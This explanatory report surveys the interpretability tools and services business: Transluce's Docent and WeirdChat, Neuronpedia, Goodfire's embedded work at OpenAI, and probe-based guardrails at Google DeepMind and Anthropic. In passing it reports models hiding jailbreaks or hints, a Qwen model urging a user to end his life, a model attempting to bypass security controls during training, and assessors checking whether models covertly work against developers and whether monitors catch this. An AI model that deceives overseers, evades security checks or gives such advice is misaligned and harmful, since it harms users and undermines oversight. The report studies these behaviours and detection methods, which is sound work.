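Transluce has since developed Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions about a model's behaviour from its activations. A decoder first turns the activations into a short list of concepts that a person can read, then uses them to answer. According to 3Blue1Brown, decoders can reveal jailbreaks and secret hints that a model hides or fails to report. Interpretability could therefore find what a model leaves out of its transcript, which Docent can't. Claude Opus 4 wrote down its doubts about the false inequality, but if it had kept them out of its written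 reasoning, a transcript reader would have seen only the bad proof.

Neuronpedia serves a similar purpose for sparse autoencoders, and covers many models. Decode Research doesn't have to train all the autoencoders itself. For example, Google DeepMind released a large set called Gemma Scope for its open-weight Gemma models. Neuronpedia turns the files into web pages, so a visitor can look up a feature without downloading anything or writing code. The site also offers steering, evaluations of autoencoders, data exports and a programming interface. Its Circuit Tracer uses a method from Anthropic, which published the code in 2025, to draw a graph that partly traces the steps between a prompt and an answer.

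Neuronpedia labels one Gemma Scope feature, in layer 34 of Gemma 2 27B, "driving drunk". A user requested a second explanation, which matches the label but refers to "neuron 4", although the page is about feature 60835. The language model that wrote it probably copied a placeholder from its instructions. According to Neuronpedia, another drunk-driving feature makes words such as "DUI", "drunk" and "sober" more likely and is active on 0.194% of tokens.

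Decode Research doesn't seem to publish figures for how many people use the site. There is also no obvious public example of a company that looked up a feature there and then changed its model or data.

### WeirdChat and the four drinks

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking a nonprofit's free resource with the repair of a model. It presents more than 1,300 patterns of strange behaviour by six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. Some are harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous, such as a model from Alibaba's Qwen family telling a user who felt like a burden on his family to end his life.

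Many of these behaviours are too rare to find by chance. Transluce assembled the collection in three stages:

1. Software searched for single prompts that trigger a given behaviour. One method gradually altered prompts to make the behaviour more likely, using access to the model's internals, while the other generated and tested prompts in bulk.
2. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers against a list of yes/no questions. An early version of the list counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm, so people reviewed examples and a language model revised the questions until the judge agreed with them.
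3. The researchers grouped similar prompts and ran them many times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of answers and others almost every time.

Access to internals helped with part of the search, but the search produces prompts rather than explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues admit they don't know why DeepSeek's model switches to Russian. They hope others will find out, perhaps with interpretability tools.

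A Goodfire researcher did this in the drink-driving case described earlier, where models approve of driving home after four drinks because everyone else has had eight. Balsam, who told the story to The Cognitive Revolution, identified him only as Kurt. Kurt found the neuron to turn up by using direct attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model contributed to its answer.

It is a neat result, but Balsam described it from memory and didn't say which model Kurt used. Balsam reported no side effects, but how much that means depends on what else Kurt tried. For example, a model that has become too sensitive to drinks might tell someone who had four glasses of water to take a taxi. A list of the test prompts would show whether Kurt checked for such errors, but Goodfire doesn't seem to have published one.

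No developer appears to have changed a released model because of this finding, and Balsam didn't claim that one had. The same seems to be true of the rest of WeirdChat, though it has been public only since July 2026 and developers may be using it privately. One of its stated purposes is to warn companies about faults they could inherit from a model they build on. A company that picked a different model because of the entries would be acting on them, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

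Neuronpedia's "driving drunk" feature wouldn't have helped Kurt much. It belongs to Gemma 2 27B, but WeirdChat tested Gemma 4 31B, and features don't carry over between models. The label also indicates only that a text is about drink-driving. To explain the bad answer, somebody has to find out how the model compares four drinks with eight.

### How to judge tools that nobody has to buy

Papers and downloads of free tools are easy to count, but outsiders can see few of the decisions made inside the organisations that use them. Free tools also have no renewals to show whether people kept using them. Transluce says that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, but any of them might have used it every day for a year or for one afternoon. Some organisations pay Transluce, which earns about a fifth of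 its funding, but it doesn't say how much of that income comes from Docent.

Nonprofits have to persuade donors, so they too have a reason to publish flattering accounts. But their users are freer to talk than a company's clients. Kapoor and colleagues put all their transcripts online, so anyone can check what they found with Docent, which is rarely possible with work done under a commercial contract.

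Transluce argues in *Toward a public science of model behavior* that public tools matter because of what they let other people do. It compares them with ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures from 2009 that gave researchers a fair way to compare image models. The field advanced as researchers tried to improve their models' scores on it. Transluce argues that developers could improve how their models behave in the same way once others can measure it, and that individual evaluators can't keep up with new models without shared tools.

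Nanda made a related case in a comment on the appeal to donors, calling Docent influential and praising Transluce for arguing that researchers can trace a model's workings through its neurons without more elaborate tools. The drink-driving case fits that claim, but some of Goodfire's staff had studied neurons for years and may not have needed Transluce to persuade them.

The opposing view is that people using a tool is weak evidence of impact unless it changes their decisions. Transluce partly accepts this. In its appeal, it describes the most likely kind of failure as moderate success, such as building tools that attract users but "do not fundamentally change the way we understand AI systems". The ImageNet comparison also supports looking for changed decisions, because people could see researchers abandoning old designs for ones that scored better.

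On balance, the argument that free tools enable others is convincing for tools that measure behaviour. Docent helped outsiders find a bad test, and they acted on the finding. For tools that read activations, the argument is still mostly a prediction. These tools have helped researchers produce more research, which may lead to useful products, but neither Monitor nor Neuronpedia has an example as solid as the leaderboard case.

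WeirdChat could also reveal changes that companies don't announce. Its prompts are public, so when a developer releases a successor to one of the six models, anyone who can run the new model can try the same prompts and count how often the strange answers recur. General improvements should also reduce strange answers to similar, unpublished prompts. A much larger drop on the published prompts would suggest that the developer had used the list to correct those answers without fixing the underlying behavior.

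## Do frontier developers buy interpretability from outside firms?

OpenAI seems to be the only frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general models) to have publicly named an outside interpretability firm that will work on its models. It signed an agreement with Goodfire in November 2026, and neither company has yet reported a change to a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built much of what such a firm could sell them in-house. Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced a similar agreement.

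### What Goodfire will do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four "embedded assessors", outside groups that will work inside the company. One of them, METR, had begun similar work at Anthropic a month earlier.

| Developer | Outside group | Task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying models' internals |
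| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment |
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Evaluate models and safety practices |

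Goodfire is the only one of these groups whose stated task centres on what happens inside a model. Transluce also builds tools that read activations, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

The summer's security incidents probably helped Goodfire get the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to the Hugging Face breach and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI promised independent assessments of its safety controls. Altman had also pledged in September to give evaluators access. But if The Information's account is right, OpenAI's leaders were talking to Goodfire in the summer, before the pledge and the accord. That suggests they wanted help with their models as well as a reply to their critics.

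The agreement doesn't yet meet the standard for a documented change. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says its researchers "will use their findings to make safety improvements", so the improvements are still a plan. It also isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire. If a change follows, comparing Goodfire's findings with those of the other three assessors will make it easier to judge whether interpretability was necessary. METR will search training records for misbehaviour, and Apollo will test models for it. If Goodfire found a fault that both of them missed, that would be good evidence for the value of examining a model's internals.

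Critics of the programme have mostly questioned the assessors' independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because Goodfire promises only "deep access" without defining it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

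These objections matter more for the other three groups than for Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public, which an assessor needs if outsiders are to trust its verdict. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it gives the public little assurance, but its findings reach the people who can change the model. Outsiders will have to rely on what OpenAI discloses and on the "learnings" that Goodfire has agreed to publish.

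### Anthropic's choice of evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR has started to receive employee-like access. It also mentions early talks with several other organisations but names only Hugging Face. Neither Hugging Face nor any of the three evaluators is an interpretability firm.

Goodfire would be an awkward choice to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it, but Goodfire's agents run partly on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire. Hiring Goodfire to debug models would raise fewer problems, but Anthropic has less need for that help because it has a large interpretability team.

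That team already does work much like Goodfire's new job at OpenAI. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search through transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. The search picks out transcripts where a feature's activation is in the top 1% of its usual range. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". The search also found attempts to bypass security controls.

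Such a search helps researchers choose which transcripts to read. Some transcripts will rank in the top 1% for any feature, even if the model behaved perfectly, so someone still has to read them and decide whether anything went wrong. The researchers who find a problem this way work for the same company as the people training the model, while an outside firm has to negotiate for similar access to them.

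Even an in-house team may struggle to influence training. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, co-host Vibhu Sapra recalled asking an Anthropic interpretability researcher how the team's ideas get back to the people who train models. He found there "wasn't too much of a connect", though Anthropic wanted one. His account is second-hand and predates the Mythos work, so it may be out of date. But it suggests that a developer could buy good findings and still not act on them.

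### Why outsiders rarely see activations

Outside testers have usually worked with a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer has little time to retrain it. Such limited access hampers interpretability firms more than other testers, because they can't run a probe or a sparse autoencoder on text alone.

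A developer can grant access at several levels:

- The tester sends prompts and reads the answers.
- The tester also sees the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token.
- The tester can read activations, and perhaps alter them.
- The tester can fine-tune the model.
- The tester receives a copy of the weights.

Developers have good reason not to give outside firms their models' weights. Someone with the weights of a leading model could run it without paying, remove its safeguards or pass it to a competitor. A leak can't be undone, and the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

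Interpretability work doesn't usually require a developer to hand over a copy of its model, though. The developer can run the model on its own machines and let visiting researchers read the activations there. OpenAI's plan includes a secure on-site environment, and its assessors can access model checkpoints, the saved versions from different stages of training. Checkpoints are particularly useful to Goodfire because it can compare a model's internals before and after a fault appears.

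Even when outside researchers work on site, they may learn how the developer trains its models, and the developer's engineers have to spend time setting up tools and answering questions. A developer with its own interpretability team may find it easier to hire a specialist than to supervise an outside firm. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire is consistent with this.

### Probes that developers built themselves

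Google DeepMind has published the most detailed account of a probe that a frontier developer built for its own product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The main difficulty was length. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores:

score = average of *w* · *x* over all tokens

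Here *x* is the list of activations for one token and *w* is the probe's list of weights. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token but sits inside 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −1. The average is −0.999, so the probe sees almost nothing but harmless code. The improved version, in simplified form, averages over short stretches and keeps the highest result:

score = highest average of *w* · *x* in any ten neighbouring tokens

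In the same example, it returns 5. Google DeepMind's actual probe also passes the activations through a small neural network and weights some tokens more than others.

| Detector | Overall error | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13% | 34% |
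| Improved probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55% | 42% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99% | 48% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google doesn't want to block programmers. A developer with other priorities might rank the detectors differently. On this measure, the language models Flash and Pro do slightly better than the probes, although the paper says in places that the probes outperform them. Elsewhere it calls the two "comparable", which is fairer, especially since the margins of error are wide.

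The probe's main advantage is that it is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language-model judge. Google DeepMind also tested using Flash to judge only the prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

Anthropic has reported similar savings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for blocking dangerous requests. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single language-model classifier the researchers started with, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage version without probes.

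Anthropic's probe-based system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for its earlier published system. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, because almost all traffic is harmless. The earlier system added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to develop probes, apart from any scientific interest in what its models had learned.

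An outside firm would probably have had trouble getting the data, even though it would have found the mathematics easy. Google DeepMind trained its probes on prompts from its own services, with personal data removed, and on attacks that security experts had written and labelled. It could also measure false alarms on Google's traffic. An outside firm would have needed access to the same data and traffic, and Google DeepMind already employed people who could train the probes. Neither developer's system used a sparse autoencoder, the more specialised tool that a firm like Goodfire might have offered.

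Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that "pretty much every frontier lab" uses probe-based guardrails, with OpenAI "maybe being the exception". The two papers support this for Google and Anthropic. OpenAI may not be an exception, since Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring uses activation probes before reviewer models. Balsam gave no example from Meta or xAI. His broader claim is plausible, but it is about how widely developers use the technique, and he didn't say that any of them had bought it from Goodfire.

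### Companies that adapt open-weight models

Companies that train models but are too small to employ an interpretability team are more natural customers than frontier developers. Many adapt an open-weight model to their own business. They have the weights, so they can let an outside firm examine the model without a frontier developer's permission.

Deng said in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that Goodfire had heard from many people who wanted to fine-tune open-weight models or train them with reinforcement learning, but found it hard to get the result they wanted without expert help. In February 2026, Goodfire was exploring "very early partnerships" for this kind of work with Rakuten and others. Rakuten would be an interesting test because it has already put one of Goodfire's detectors into production and could now decide whether to let Goodfire help change a model.

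Another reason to inspect a downloaded model, Bissell said, is that some Chinese models, including Qwen and DeepSeek's R1, have a political slant. A European bank using Qwen to answer customers might want to remove the slant without making the model worse at arithmetic or Mandarin. Bissell said researchers can see where the slant is represented inside the model. The bank could instead fine-tune the model on a few thousand balanced answers, so an interpretability firm would have to show that its edit was cheaper or had fewer side effects.

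Goodfire's Deng acknowledged that steering through the company's first programming interface "fell short of black box techniques like prompting or fine tuning". The company has since moved towards helping customers train models, where its tools can work alongside fine-tuning instead of replacing it.

Companies that adapt models are also wary of sharing the weights, which may contain knowledge from their private data. Goodfire announced in May 2026 that an independent security audit, known as SOC 2 Type II, had found no exceptions. Large companies often require such an audit before they sign with a supplier, so it removes an obstacle to a sale, but it isn't evidence of one.

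### Inspecting a trillion-parameter model

Interpretability firms can serve these customers only if their tools work on the models the customers use. In 2023 Anthropic published influential work on sparse autoencoders using a model with one layer and 512 neurons. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two autoencoders that Goodfire later trained on R1, which has 671 billion parameters. By February 2026 Goodfire had moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

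Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains that a larger model represents more concepts, so its autoencoder needs more training examples. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The activations came from a single layer and filled about 33 terabytes after compression.

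At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken 347 days. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, a free program for running large models quickly. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Goodfire feeds the model finished texts instead of having it write new ones. The model can process many tokens of a finished text at once, whereas it has to write one token at a time.
2. The program splits Kimi's weights across eight graphics processors, each of which does part of every calculation. Goodfire copies the activations at a point where the processors have just combined their results.
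3. Each copy goes into spare memory on the processor, so the model can carry on. Separate processes then move it to ordinary memory and write it to disk.
4. Software works out which activations belong to which words. This is necessary because SGLang saves time by mixing unrelated texts in one batch and cutting long texts into pieces.

A mistake in the last step would match activations with the wrong words, and the labels for the resulting features would be nonsense.

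With this method, a group of eight processors handles 14,000 tokens a second. Ten such groups finished the job in six hours, compared with nearly a week for a simpler approach on the same hardware. The job used 480 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,440 at an assumed $3 an hour. Training the autoencoder and labelling its features cost extra, and a customer who wanted to study several layers would have to store far more data. Any company that can run Kimi can still afford the computing, but most of them lack engineers who can do the rest of the work.

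Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody else, except Anthropic and perhaps a couple of other places, could study and train models of this size the way Silico allows. Balsam has a commercial interest in making that claim, and Goodfire has weakened its advantage by publishing so much of the method. A good engineering team could probably reproduce the collection of activations in a few weeks. For a company with one model and one question, though, paying Goodfire may be cheaper than taking those engineers off other work.

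It is less clear what customers would do with the result. In a live demonstration, Bissell asked Kimi to look for a bug in a large body of code, then increased the strength of feature 43205. Within seconds the model was reasoning and answering in Gen Z slang, while still using its software tools correctly. He mentioned conciseness as a more practical feature to adjust. Sapra liked the demonstration but wondered what anyone would use live steering for in a product. That is a fair question, because a customer can ask Kimi to be brief.

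Detectors may be easier to sell. During a one-day internal hackathon, Goodfire's staff used Silico to train cyberattack guardrails for Kimi K3, a newer model in the same family. A company that downloads Kimi has to supply its own guardrails, whereas Google and Anthropic have to build them for the models they develop.
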